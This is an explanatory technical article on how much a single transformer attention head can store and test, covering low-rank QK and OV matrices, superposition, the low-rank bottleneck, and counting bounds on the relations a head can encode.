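# How much a single attention head can store and test, and how trained models exceed the simple estimates

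## What an attention head computes and what its capacity could mean

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers revises these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the result. A typical layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately, and attention heads, which move information between tokens. For example, attention heads let a model connect the word "she" to a name earlier in the sentence. A layer may have a dozen heads or a hundred.

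A head works in far fewer dimensions than the model around it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives 64 or 128 as common widths for a head, while the vectors it reads have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. These figures suggest that a head of width 64 can test for, or store, about 64 separate things. This simple estimate is correct for some tasks but wrong by a large factor for others. Telling the two cases apart requires the arithmetic of a single head, some geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and care with the word "capacity", which can refer to several quantities.

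### The arithmetic of one head

Each token has a vector of length d_model, the model width, which passes from layer to layer. Every head and every MLP adds its output to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

A head has four weight matrices. Training sets their entries, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. Three of them turn a token's vector x into shorter vectors of length d_head, the head dimension:

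q = W_Q x (the query), k = W_K x (the key), v = W_V x (the value)

To update one token, the head computes a score for that token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the updated token's query with the other token's key, or with its own. The head divides each score by √d_head, because a dot product of longer vectors sums more terms and would otherwise tend to grow with the width. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to length d_model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation in this form.

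Suppose a model of width 4 processes the text "Anna said she" with an attention head of dimension 2. The first three coordinates of the residual stream represent "name", "verb" and "pronoun", and the fourth is initially empty. The head is updating "she", whose query is (2, 1).

| Token | Vector x | Key | Score | Score / √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.85 | (1, 0) |
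| said | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | (0, 1) |
| she | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.85, 0.10). Suppose W_O writes the first number into the fourth coordinate of the stream and the second into the "verb" coordinate. The head's output is then (0, 0.10, 0, 0.85), and adding it to the vector for "she" gives (0, 0.10, 1, 0.85). Later layers can use the fourth coordinate as a sign that this pronoun goes with a name. The 0.10 comes from "said", which the softmax did not fully remove. Other heads in the layer run the same procedure in parallel with their own weights, and each adds its output to the stream.

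### Two matrices of low rank

The query and the key matter only through their dot product, so the two matrices that produce them collapse into one. For a query token x and a key token y,

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_QK y, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The head's query-key (QK) matrix is d_model × d_model, but its rank is at most d_head. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. Multiplying by the QK matrix passes the input through a vector of only d_head numbers, so the output can vary in at most d_head independent directions. Dividing by √d_head rescales the matrix but does not change its rank.

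The head's value-output (OV) part is the product W_OV = W_O W_V, again a square matrix of size d_model, and *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) states that its rank is also at most d_head. The QK part determines where the head attends, while the OV part determines what the head takes from the attended token and where in the residual stream it writes the result.

Elhage and colleagues show that one can study where a head attends separately from what it copies, because the head's output is a linear function of the token vectors when the attention weights are held fixed. This separation also causes errors. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and it copies the same information from "keep" each time. It must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at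 mind". They found that such errors were common in the weights of their small one-layer models. Making the head wider would not remove them.

The running example is a head of the size used in GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, each with a head dimension of 64. W_Q and W_K each have 64 × 768 = 49,152 entries, which makes 98,304 query and key weights per head, and W_V and W_O together have as many again. The product of the query and key weights, W_QK, has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but they cannot vary freely because a matrix of this size and of rank 64 has only 94,208 degrees of freedom. This is 4,096 (64 × 64) fewer than the number of query and key weights. The difference is redundancy, since transforming all queries by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and undoing the change in the keys gives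 exactly the same scores.

### Features, superposition and interference

In the "Anna said she" example, each coordinate had its own meaning. This is seldom true in trained models, so researchers describe them in terms of features instead. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is a first name" or "this text is in French", that the model represents as a direction in its activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that a strict definition is hard to give, but they lean towards defining a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. In their working picture, a token's vector is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of the feature. A later component reads off one feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction.

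This reading is exact when all directions are orthogonal. But a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and many more features than that may be useful to a model. In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The overlap between these directions causes errors in the readings, called interference.

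"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) demonstrates this trade-off with a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The network can still recover the features because two are rarely active together, and because the nonlinear step that follows can remove small false readings.

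Two random directions are typically much closer to perpendicular in a high-dimensional space than in the plane. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that the first direction lies along an axis, their overlap is a single coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical overlap is 1/√d, which is 0.125 for d = 64 and 0.036 for d = 768.

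Large overlaps become exponentially rare as d grows. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A set of N directions has fewer than N²/2 pairs, so a set in which no pair overlaps by more than ε must exist if N is at most exp(dε²/4). With ε = 0.3 and d = 768, this guarantees about 32 million directions. With the same ε and d = 64, the width of a head, it guarantees only four, so the argument doesn't improve on the 64 directions available by choosing orthogonal ones.

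Many more directions fit when they are arranged deliberately rather than at random. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used numerical optimisation to push sets of vectors apart in spaces of 32 to 4,096 dimensions. A formula fitted to the results gives about d·exp(dε²/1.293) directions in d dimensions with a maximum overlap of ε. For d = 64 and ε = 0.3, that is roughly 5,500. For the language model Llama 2 7B, with a model width of 4,096 and an estimated tolerance of 0.0645, a fuller version of the fit gives about 40 million directions, compared with 277 for the best random arrangements. The 40 million figure is uncertain because Guha infers the tolerance from the vocabulary vectors by a rule of thumb, and changing it from 0.06 to 0.09 changes the result by orders of magnitude. The figure also counts the directions that could fit, which may be many more than the model has learned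 to use.

Interference also has a lower bound. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite the known result that among ν unit vectors in d dimensions, with ν larger than d, some pair must overlap by at least √((ν − d)/(d(ν − 1))). For 128 vectors in 64 dimensions this bound is 0.089, and it rises towards 1/√d, or 0.125, as the number of vectors grows. When vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap therefore can't be much smaller than the typical overlap between random directions, which is also about 1/√d. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined.

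The harm from an overlap of 1/√d depends on how many features are active at once. If s other features are present at full strength and their errors have random signs, the errors add up to about √(s/d). In 768 dimensions, sixteen active features disturb a reading by about 0.14, which is well below a threshold halfway between 0 and 1. In 64 dimensions, the same sixteen disturb it by 0.5. Features that interfere little with each other in the residual stream can therefore interfere seriously once the head has compressed them into a query or a key.

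### The naive count

Any matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 simple pieces, each the product of one column direction and one row direction. The singular value decomposition finds such pieces, with all the column directions orthogonal to one another and all the row directions too. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use it to rewrite the score:

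score = σ₁(u₁ · x)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(u₂ · x)(v₂ · y) + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄ · x)(v₆₄ · y)

Each term in the attention score multiplies a reading at the query token by a reading at the key token, scaled by a number σ. A term is large only if both readings are large, so it works like a test for two conditions at once, such as "the query token is a pronoun" and "the key token is a name". A feature pair is one feature at the query and one at the key whose joint presence should raise the score. Some researchers call this a skip feature-bigram. If each of the head's 64 terms tests one feature pair, the head can test 64 pairs, which is the naive count. For the OV part, the naive count is one stored item per head dimension.

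Small trained models sometimes match the naive count of one feature pair per head dimension. Franco and colleagues trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and a head of width 10, whose only task was to attend when one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large σ, and its two directions matched the two features, so one whole dimension of the head was used for one feature pair. In a larger run with 20 feature pairs, the features again lined up with the directions of the decomposition, and more important pairs had larger σ values. Franco and colleagues call the head dimension the "head capacity".

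Their measurements on real language models also fit this picture. In heads of Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough to explain why a head attended from one token to another. This counts only the terms used for one pair of tokens in one kind of sentence. Over a large body of text, the same head might use the same few directions for many different features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, likewise found several feature pairs contributing to a single decision in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentioned an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later broke off after "Aunt Mary". The heads that helped to supply "Sue" combined a match between "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'" with an independent match between two features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The features in one pair did not interact strongly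 with those in the other, so the heads needed at least two terms.

The weak point of the naive count is the step from terms to features. The rank limits how many products the score contains, but not how many features have a component along u₁. In a residual stream with thousands of overlapping features, a great many will have one. The toy runs of Franco and colleagues mostly kept the number of relevant features within the head dimension, where a head does not need to use one term for several features.

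Lee and colleagues trained single heads of width 8 or 16 to pick out, from 16 tokens, the one whose two hidden codes matched those of a query token. When the codes together had no more coordinates than the head had dimensions, the trained head gave each coordinate its own component, in line with the naive count. When there were more coordinates than dimensions, the coordinates shared components in superposition. With codes made of plus and minus signs, the heads still chose correctly about 99% of the time, in settings with up to 24 coordinates in 16 dimensions. With continuous codes and a width of 8, accuracy fell to around 85%. These results show that a head can exceed the naive count, although the excess was only half and a choice among 16 tokens leaves room for a good deal of error.

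### What "capacity" can refer to

How far a head can go beyond the naive count depends on what one is counting.

To define how many relations the query and key weights can encode, Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, treats each relation as an arrow between items. An arrow from "she" to "Anna" means that "she" should attend to "Anna" whenever both appear. The capacity of an attention layer is the number of arrows it can hold such that, for any selection of the items as context, it recovers all the arrows among them and no others. Adler measures the layer's resources by its total key dimension, D_K, which is the number of heads multiplied by the head dimension, or 12 × 64 = 768 per layer in GPT-2 small. Capacity is also limited by the bit budget, which is a different kind of limit from rank. A fixed number of weights, each with a finite number of usable bits,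 can distinguish only a limited number of sets of relations.

Capacity can also mean the number of items that the value and output weights can store. A head that attends to "France" may write a direction into the residual stream that makes "Paris" more likely, and the same weights may do this for "Japan" and "Tokyo" and many other pairs. Elhage and colleagues note that for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of effects from attended token to predicted token has about 2.5 billion entries. The head in the running example has only 98,304 value and output weights, so most of the entries cannot be independent of one another. Adler distinguishes this kind of storage from the encoding of relations and warns that bounds on one do not directly give bounds on the other.

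Both of these quantities concern what training has put into the weights, whereas how much a head can select and combine from one context concerns a single use of the head on a single text. A head might encode thousands of relations in its query and key weights, but at each token it would still return one weighted average, a vector of 64 numbers. *Free Energy Mixer* points out that all the output coordinates of a head depend on the same attention weights. In the example with "Anna said she", the head could not take the first value coordinate from "Anna" alone and the second from "said" alone. It mixed both coordinates in the proportions 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. A layer can use several heads to take different things from different tokens. It may also spread one attention behaviour over several heads that each take part in other behaviours, which researchers call attention superposition.

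## What a small head dimension rules out, and what it does not

A head's scores for a whole text form a square table, with a row for each key token and a column for each query token. GPT-2 small reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so each head's table can hold about a million scores. Like the QK matrix, the table has rank at most 64. Every column is therefore a weighted sum of the same 64 columns, so the head cannot set all the scores independently. How much this matters depends on whether a task needs particular scores or only needs the right token to score highest.

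### The low-rank bottleneck

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, asked when a head can produce any attention pattern one might want. A pattern here is a table of positive attention weights in which each column adds up to one. Their theorem has two halves, for a text of n tokens and a head of dimension d:

- If d is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for every pattern there are query and key weights that produce it exactly.
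- If d is smaller than n, there are token vectors and a pattern that no query and key weights can produce.

The proof of the first half constructs the query and key weights. When the token vectors are linearly independent, some matrix turns the first token's vector into (1, 0, 0, …), the second's into (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. Building this matrix into both the query and the key weights gives each token its own coordinate, so the scores for all pairs of tokens form an n × n matrix whose entries can be chosen freely. The proof sets each entry to √d times the logarithm of the desired attention weight. The head's division by √d cancels the factor, and the exponential in the softmax cancels the logarithm. The desired weights already add up to one, so the softmax's normalization leaves them unchanged.

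For the second half, Bhojanapalli and colleagues give one counterexample, with a head of dimension 1 and two tokens whose vectors are the numbers 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the weights, so it scores both tokens equally and cannot split its attention 75 to 25. This is weak support for a general limit, because a token with a zero vector would have the same problem in a head of any dimension.

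A more general limit comes from the rank of the score table. Adding a constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change its attention weights, so the scores that produce a pattern must equal the logarithms of its weights plus one constant per query. These constants change the table's rank by at most one. A head of dimension 64 produces scores of rank at most 64, so it can only produce patterns whose logarithms form a table of rank 65 or less. If every token can attend to every other, almost all patterns over 66 or more tokens break this condition.

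The theorem allows the weights to be chosen to suit a single text, whereas a trained head must use the same weights for all texts. It also covers only one head. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, note that it implies nothing about how well a layer of narrow heads can compute a given function, or about whether more heads can make up for a low rank.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained models to see whether the bottleneck had practical effects. The head dimension is usually the model width divided by the number of heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. In BERT-large, a Google language model with a width of 1,024, going from 8 heads to 32 cut the head dimension from 128 to 32 and kept the parameter count at 336 million. The score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, fell from 90.9 to 90.5, and accuracy on MNLI, a test of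 whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 85.0% to 84.4%. The drop fits the theorem, since most of the training texts were 128 tokens long, but it is small for a fourfold cut in head dimension.

They then set the head dimension independently of the number of heads. In models of width 512 with heads of dimension 128, going from 8 heads to 32 raised the SQuAD score from 89.6 to 90.95. Widening each of 8 heads from 32 dimensions to 256 raised it from 88.5 to 90.3. Both changes also added parameters (the second took the model from 130 million to 218 million), so the gains can't be attributed to rank alone. Comparing models with similar parameter counts gives better evidence. The model with 32 heads of dimension 128 matched the best BERT-large scores with half the model width and 319 million parameters.

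Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended making the head dimension as large as the sequence length, but later designers did not follow this advice. Amsel and colleagues list well-known transformers from 2017 to 2024 with widths from 512 to 18,432. All of them have head dimensions between 64 and 256, although many process thousands of tokens at a time. If a head needed one dimension for each token it might select, these models should have worked badly.

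### A thousand targets in two dimensions

Selecting one token out of n takes only two dimensions. Suppose n keys of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, and each query is identical to the key it should find. The score between a query and a key is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the matching key and less than 1 for every other key. Each query therefore has its highest score with its own key, for any n, although the table of scores has rank 2.

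The difficulty is the small margin between the correct key's score and the highest score of a wrong key. Neighbouring keys are 2π/n radians apart, so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/n), or about 2π²/n². For 1,000 keys this is about 0.00002. Softmax responds to differences between scores, so the head must multiply its scores by a large factor for such a small margin to have much effect. To keep the same attention weight on the correct key as n grows, the head must increase this factor roughly in proportion to n².

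If 1,000 keys have random directions in 64 dimensions, the largest overlap among their roughly half a million pairs is typically about 0.55. The smallest margin is then about 0.45, and most keys have a larger one. The table compares the two arrangements. The factor shown is the one that gives the correct key 90% of the attention.

| Keys | Margin on the circle | Factor needed | Worst margin, 64 random dimensions | Factor needed |
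|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 15 | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 1,500 | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 146,000 | 0.45 | 9.9 |

Ten times as many keys require a factor about a hundred times as large on the circle, but in 64 dimensions the factor rises by less than 3. The random arrangement adds very little to the factor, since even 1,000 orthogonal keys, which would take 1,000 dimensions, would need a factor of 9.1. A head of dimension 64 reaches a factor of 9.9 with queries and keys of length 9, or coordinates of about 1.1 on average.

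A small margin also leaves little room for error. With 1,000 keys on the circle, an error in the query of 0.3% of its length can make a neighbouring key win. In the 64-dimensional arrangement, even the closest pair of keys can withstand an error of up to 47%. Rounding can also erase the difference between scores, because a common 16-bit number format cannot distinguish 1 from 0.99998. The extra dimensions provide a larger margin, which lets the head tolerate more of the interference that superposition causes.

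### Logarithmic dimension

The dimension needed for a fixed margin grows only logarithmically with the number of keys. The bound on random overlaps given earlier guarantees n directions with no overlap above ε once the dimension reaches 4 ln(n)/ε². For ε = 0.5 this is 16 ln(n), or 111 dimensions for a thousand keys and 221 for a million. Each doubling of the number of keys adds about 11 dimensions. Fewer dimensions can be enough, as the example with 64 dimensions shows, but no arrangement can avoid logarithmic growth, because keys with a fixed margin must also stay a fixed distance apart, and the number of such keys that fit in d dimensions is at most exponential in d.

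*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to build queries that each concentrate their attention on copies of one matching key. In D dimensions, the overlaps are at most √(6 log(2n)/D).

Often a token should attend to several others at once, and then the arrangement of the keys matters more. If four keys lie at the corners of a square, no query in the plane can score two opposite corners above the other two, because the keys that score above any threshold lie on one side of a straight line. Two more dimensions make this possible. If the key at angle t is (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), a query that uses only the last two coordinates can score two opposite keys equally and above the rest. In general, 2k dimensions are enough to select any k out of n keys, although the margins again become tiny when n is large.

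Selecting every possible subset of the keys does require a head dimension that grows with the number of keys. A head with 64 dimensions can select every subset of 65 keys in general position, but not of any larger set. The naive count is therefore roughly right for tasks that require selecting arbitrary sets of targets of any size.

Patterns in which each token attends to only a few others need a much smaller head dimension. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, proved that one fixed set of query and key weights can approximate every pattern in which each token attends to at most k others and receives attention from at most k. For a fixed accuracy, a head dimension that grows with the square of k and the logarithm of the text length is enough.

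Their proof factors a table of target scores, with zeros for the pairs that should get almost no attention, into one long vector for each query and one for each key. It then compresses all of these vectors with the same random projection. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this changes their dot products only slightly if the compressed dimension is of order log n. Each token's vector holds its compressed query in one half and its compressed key in the other, so the fixed weights only have to select the first half for the query and the second for the key.

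The formula's constants are large. For a text of 512 tokens in which each token has one target and every wrong token is limited to 15% of the correct token's weight, it requires about 3,400 dimensions. This is useless as a guarantee, because 512 dimensions already allow any pattern. In simulations, Likhosherstov and colleagues achieved this case with 300 dimensions, half of which their construction doesn't use. The construction also fixes the correct token's score at about 3.3 in advance, and larger scores would have allowed fewer dimensions. For texts of 512 to 3,072 tokens, the smallest dimension that worked followed a logarithmic curve in all twelve settings they tried.

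Bhojanapalli and colleagues choose the weights for a fixed set of token vectors. Likhosherstov and colleagues do the reverse, which is closer to the situation of a trained head, whose weights are already fixed. But their theorem assumes that earlier layers can supply whatever token vectors the pattern requires.

A simple count can't determine which patterns are possible. *On the Expressive Flexibility of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2023), a later version of the work, considers the mildest useful requirement, that each token give every wanted target more weight than every unwanted one. For any fixed head dimension above 1, deciding whether a given pattern can meet even this requirement is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

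### Where rank does bind

In the examples so far, each query pointed in the direction of its own key, so with enough dimensions the correct score was well above the others. Amsel and colleagues studied a task without this advantage. The input is a set of points x₁, …, x_N on the unit sphere in d dimensions and another point y, and the output is the xᵢ closest to y. All the points are random, so usually none of the xᵢ is very close to y.

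A single full-rank head does this easily. For points on the unit sphere, the squared distance between x and y is 2 − 2(x · y), so the closest point is the one with the largest dot product. The head only needs a QK matrix that is a large multiple of the identity, and values that copy the points unchanged. The same weights work for any number of points.

A narrow head is much less accurate. Suppose d is 768 and there are two points to choose from. The dot products of y with the two points typically differ by only about 0.05, and this difference is the sum of small contributions from all 768 dimensions. A head of dimension 64 that makes the same comparison using only 64 of these dimensions picks the closer point about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

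Twelve such heads could together cover all 768 dimensions, but this would not restore the full comparison. Each head applies softmax to its own partial scores, so the scores are never added together.

Amsel and colleagues prove that even a very large number of narrow heads is not enough. Their theorem takes two points at right angles to each other, with all directions equally likely, and a single attention layer of H heads of rank r. If r is at most d − 3, then reaching a mean squared error below a threshold of order 1/d requires

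H > C · 2^(d − (r + 1) · log₂(2d/r))

where C is a constant. With the dimensions of GPT-2 small, d = 768 and r = 64, the exponent is about 470. For larger errors ε, and for d more than about 15 times r, the required number of heads grows roughly as (d/r)^(1/ε). The theorem does not give values for the constants, so it describes how fast the number of heads must grow and doesn't supply an exact count. When r is half of d, the exponent is negative and the formula excludes nothing.

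The theorem also covers heads that weight the two points by any function of y and the points' r-dimensional keys, with value and output weights of any rank, so a different softmax or position encoding would not help. The proof splits the nearest-neighbour function into independent components, as one splits a sound into frequencies. Because the task treats all directions alike, components of the same degree are equally strong. The weighting in a head of rank r depends on the points along only r directions, so the head can match only a small share of these components, and the layer needs an enormous number of heads to match most of them.

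Adding a second layer can overcome the limit, at least for two points. A rank-1 head with random weights picks the closer point slightly more than half the time, with an advantage of order 1/√d. Amsel and colleagues put many such heads in the first layer and use the second to take a majority vote. This construction needs on the order of d³/ε² heads, which is large but not exponential, and extra coordinates that label the points so that the second layer can count the votes. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with rank below d can approximate the function for every number of points.

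Their experiments used complete transformers, including MLPs, on sets of 16 points in 64 dimensions. The task was to find the point farthest from each point, because the nearest would have been the point itself. In one-layer models, heads of dimension 64 learned the task, while heads of dimension 32 failed at every head count that they tried. Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The best low-rank model, with five layers and heads of dimension 32, did no better than a one-layer model with a single full-rank head, although by the researchers' count its attention layers had 80 times as many parameters. This comparison leaves out some five-layer runs that trained poorly. The failure at dimension 32 is informative because the theorem's formula gives no bound at that dimension.

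The trained one-layer models also learned the expected solution. Their QK matrices were close to the identity multiplied by a negative number with magnitude above 1,000, which gives the farthest point the highest score. When the researchers increased the number of points, full-rank models stayed accurate but low-rank models got worse.

### Regression in context, and language

The same limit appears in a widely studied test of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. Each input contains pairs of a random vector x and a number w · x, where w is a hidden vector that changes between inputs. The model must predict w · x for a new x. To use the examples well, it has to compare whole vectors, and no direction matters more than another.

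Amsel and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on this task with 20-dimensional vectors. At a model width of 48, models with one head of dimension 48 or two heads of dimension 24 were clearly more accurate than models with 8 heads of dimension 6 or 16 heads of dimension 3. All of these models had the same number of parameters.

*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) varied the sizes more systematically in 6-layer transformers with 8 heads. Across a range of model sizes, the models failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the input vectors, and became accurate once it was.

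A model of width 512 learned the task with one head but not with 8 standard heads. Kuang and colleagues then replaced each head's QK matrix with a product of two block-structured matrices, which has full rank but far fewer parameters than an unrestricted matrix. With this change, a model with 8 heads learned the task at a width of only 256. The standard 8-head model therefore failed because the rank of its scores was too low, not because the layer was divided into 8 heads.

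Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling does not appear to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained small models on web text, one character at a time, with heads that used all 64 dimensions only for tokens close together and 32 for tokens in different halves of the text. These models reached a lower error than standard ones for the same amount of computation, so the lost dimensions can't have mattered much for distant tokens.

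*OpenAttention* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up attention, supports the same conclusion. The method ranks keys by their scores within a 32-dimensional subspace fitted to the queries, then reads only the best candidates in full. With a sixteenth of the usual reads, it selected 97% of the 32 highest-scoring keys. The 32 fitted dimensions were therefore enough to find nearly all the top-scoring tokens, even though they could not have reproduced every score exactly.

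## How many relations the query and key weights can encode

A small head dimension limits the attention patterns that a head can produce over a single text. Across all the texts that a model reads, the same head may have to relate many thousands of pairs of tokens, only a few of which appear in any one text. Adler proves a limit on how many such relations one layer can encode by comparing the number of bits needed to specify them with the number of bits in the query and key weights.

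### Relational Graph Recognition

Relational Graph Recognition is Adler's name for the task of recovering arrows between items. The m items and m′ arrows form a directed graph, and each item is represented by a fixed vector of length d_model. In any context, the layer must find exactly the arrows among the items present.

Suppose the arrows are "Japan → Tokyo", "Japan → yen" and "France → Paris". In a context with "Japan", "France" and "Tokyo", the layer must connect "Japan" to "Tokyo" and leave "France" unconnected. If "Paris" replaces "Tokyo", the layer must connect "France" to "Paris" and leave "Japan" unconnected. The graph and the weights stay the same across contexts.

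The layer uses a single threshold, τ, to decide whether a pair of items is related. The simpler of Adler's two models has no softmax, and the layer treats a pair as related if its score is above τ in at least one head. The score doesn't depend on the rest of the context, so a layer that classifies all pairs correctly is correct in every context. In the second model, each head applies softmax over the context, and the layer compares the sum of the heads' attention weights with τ. Both models leave out the value and output weights because Adler wants to measure only the decision about where to attend.

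### Counting graphs and weight settings

With three items there are six possible arrows, and 15 graphs with two arrows. If a layer's weights hold only three bits in total, they have eight possible settings. Each setting always produces the same answers, so it can be correct for only one graph, and at least seven of the 15 graphs have no setting that recovers them.

The general argument has three steps:

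1. Each of the m items can have an arrow to any of the m − 1 others, which makes m(m − 1) possible arrows. The number of graphs with exactly m′ arrows is the number of ways to choose m′ of these, written C(m(m − 1), m′).
2. The heads of the layer together have 2 · d_model · D_K query and key weights, where D_K is the total key dimension. The threshold adds one more number. If each of these holds b usable bits, there are 2^(b(2 · d_model · D_K + 1)) possible settings.
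3. A layer design that can recover every graph with m′ arrows needs at least as many settings as there are graphs.

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

b(2 · d_model · D_K + 1) ≥ log₂ C(m(m − 1), m′)

The right-hand side is at least m′ · log₂(m(m − 1)/m′). If b is a constant, D_K must therefore be at least of order

(m′ / d_model) · log(m² / m′)

The logarithm reflects the number of bits needed to specify each relation. More items require more bits because there are more possible relations to choose from. The model width appears in the denominator because each key dimension comes with 2 · d_model weights, so a head of the same dimension has more weights in a wider model and can encode more relations.

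The argument makes no assumption about how the layer combines its heads, so it applies to both of Adler's models. The same kind of count works for other components. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) applies it to MLPs that store facts. If each of K keys can have any of V values, there are V^K possible sets of facts, so the weights need at least that many possible settings.

### The count for one head

A head in GPT-2 small has 98,304 query and key weights. There are 99,990,000 possible arrows among 10,000 items. If each weight holds one bit, there are more graphs than weight settings once a graph has more than about 6,400 relations, which is a hundred times the naive count of 64.

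At this point each relation takes about 15.4 bits. Picking one relation out of 100 million takes 26.6 bits, but the order of the 6,400 relations doesn't matter, which saves about 11.2 bits per relation. Each head dimension has 768 query weights and 768 key weights. At one bit per weight, these 1,536 bits can encode about 100 relations, whereas the naive count allows only one.

One bit per weight is a cautious assumption. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier measurements on trained language models. One found about 2 bits per parameter for facts in made-up biographies, and the other found about 3.6 bits for random sequences. The first figure fell to 1 bit when the models saw each fact 100 times during training instead of 1,000. These are averages over whole models, so the query and key weights could hold more or less.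 The table shows the largest number of arbitrary relations that the count allows for one head.

| Items | 1 bit per weight | 2 bits | 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,700 | 30,500 | 66,800 |
| 10,000 | 6,400 | 13,800 | 26,600 |
| 50,000 | 4,800 | 10,200 | 19,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,300 | 6,900 | 12,800 |

Doubling the bits slightly more than doubles the limit on the number of relations, because each relation needs fewer bits as the graph becomes denser. Increasing the number of items from 10,000 to a million only halves the limit. With 314 items or fewer, the counting argument rules out no graph even at one bit per weight, because 98,304 bits are enough to record whether each possible arrow is present.

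At one bit per weight, a layer of 12 heads can encode at most about 104,000 relations among 10,000 items, compared with a naive count of 768.

These figures include 4,096 redundant weights in each head, because a matching change in the keys cancels any change of basis in the queries. Leaving them out lowers the limit from about 6,400 relations to 6,100. The loss is smaller for weights that can take only two values, such as +1 and −1, because most changes of basis would produce values that the weights cannot take. The remaining redundancy, from reordering the head's 64 dimensions or flipping their signs in both the queries and the keys, wastes about 360 bits, or 23 relations.

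### Weights of unlimited precision

The count depends on each weight having a limited number of usable bits. If weights were real numbers with endless digits, a single weight could in principle encode all 100 million possible arrows, using one digit per arrow to mark whether it is present. The weights would then have infinitely many settings, so comparing that number with the number of graphs would give no limit.

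In theory, deep networks can store data in this way. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, construct a transformer that memorises a label for each of N sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each parameter needs about √N bits, so the total is still about N bits. The total could not be much lower, because there are 2^N ways to give N sequences yes-or-no labels. For a million sequences, the construction would need on the order of a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each, while real models usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer.

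Adler's second version of the bound replaces the limit on bits with a margin, γ. Every related pair must score at least τ + γ, and every unrelated pair at most τ − γ. This version also sets a fixed limit on the size of the weights and item vectors, because otherwise a layer could reach any margin by scaling up all its weights.

Under these conditions, a small change in the weights changes every score only slightly. If two settings are close enough, no pair's score can cross the gap, so both settings encode the same graph. Adler covers the space of allowed weights with small regions of radius γ/4, each of which can contain settings for at most one graph. The number of regions is at most (C/γ)^(2 · d_model · D_K + 1), where C is a constant. Comparing this with the number of graphs gives the same bound as before, with log₂(C/γ) in place of b.

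The size limit is strict because it applies to the sum of the squares of all the layer's query weights, and likewise for the keys. Adler writes that the paper's constructions that reach the bound satisfy the conditions, but the weights in the main construction have a typical size of about 1. Shrinking them to meet the limit also shrinks the margin, to about 1/(4m). The term log₂(C/γ) then grows with log m and cancels the logarithm in the bound. The version with a fixed number of bits does not have this problem.

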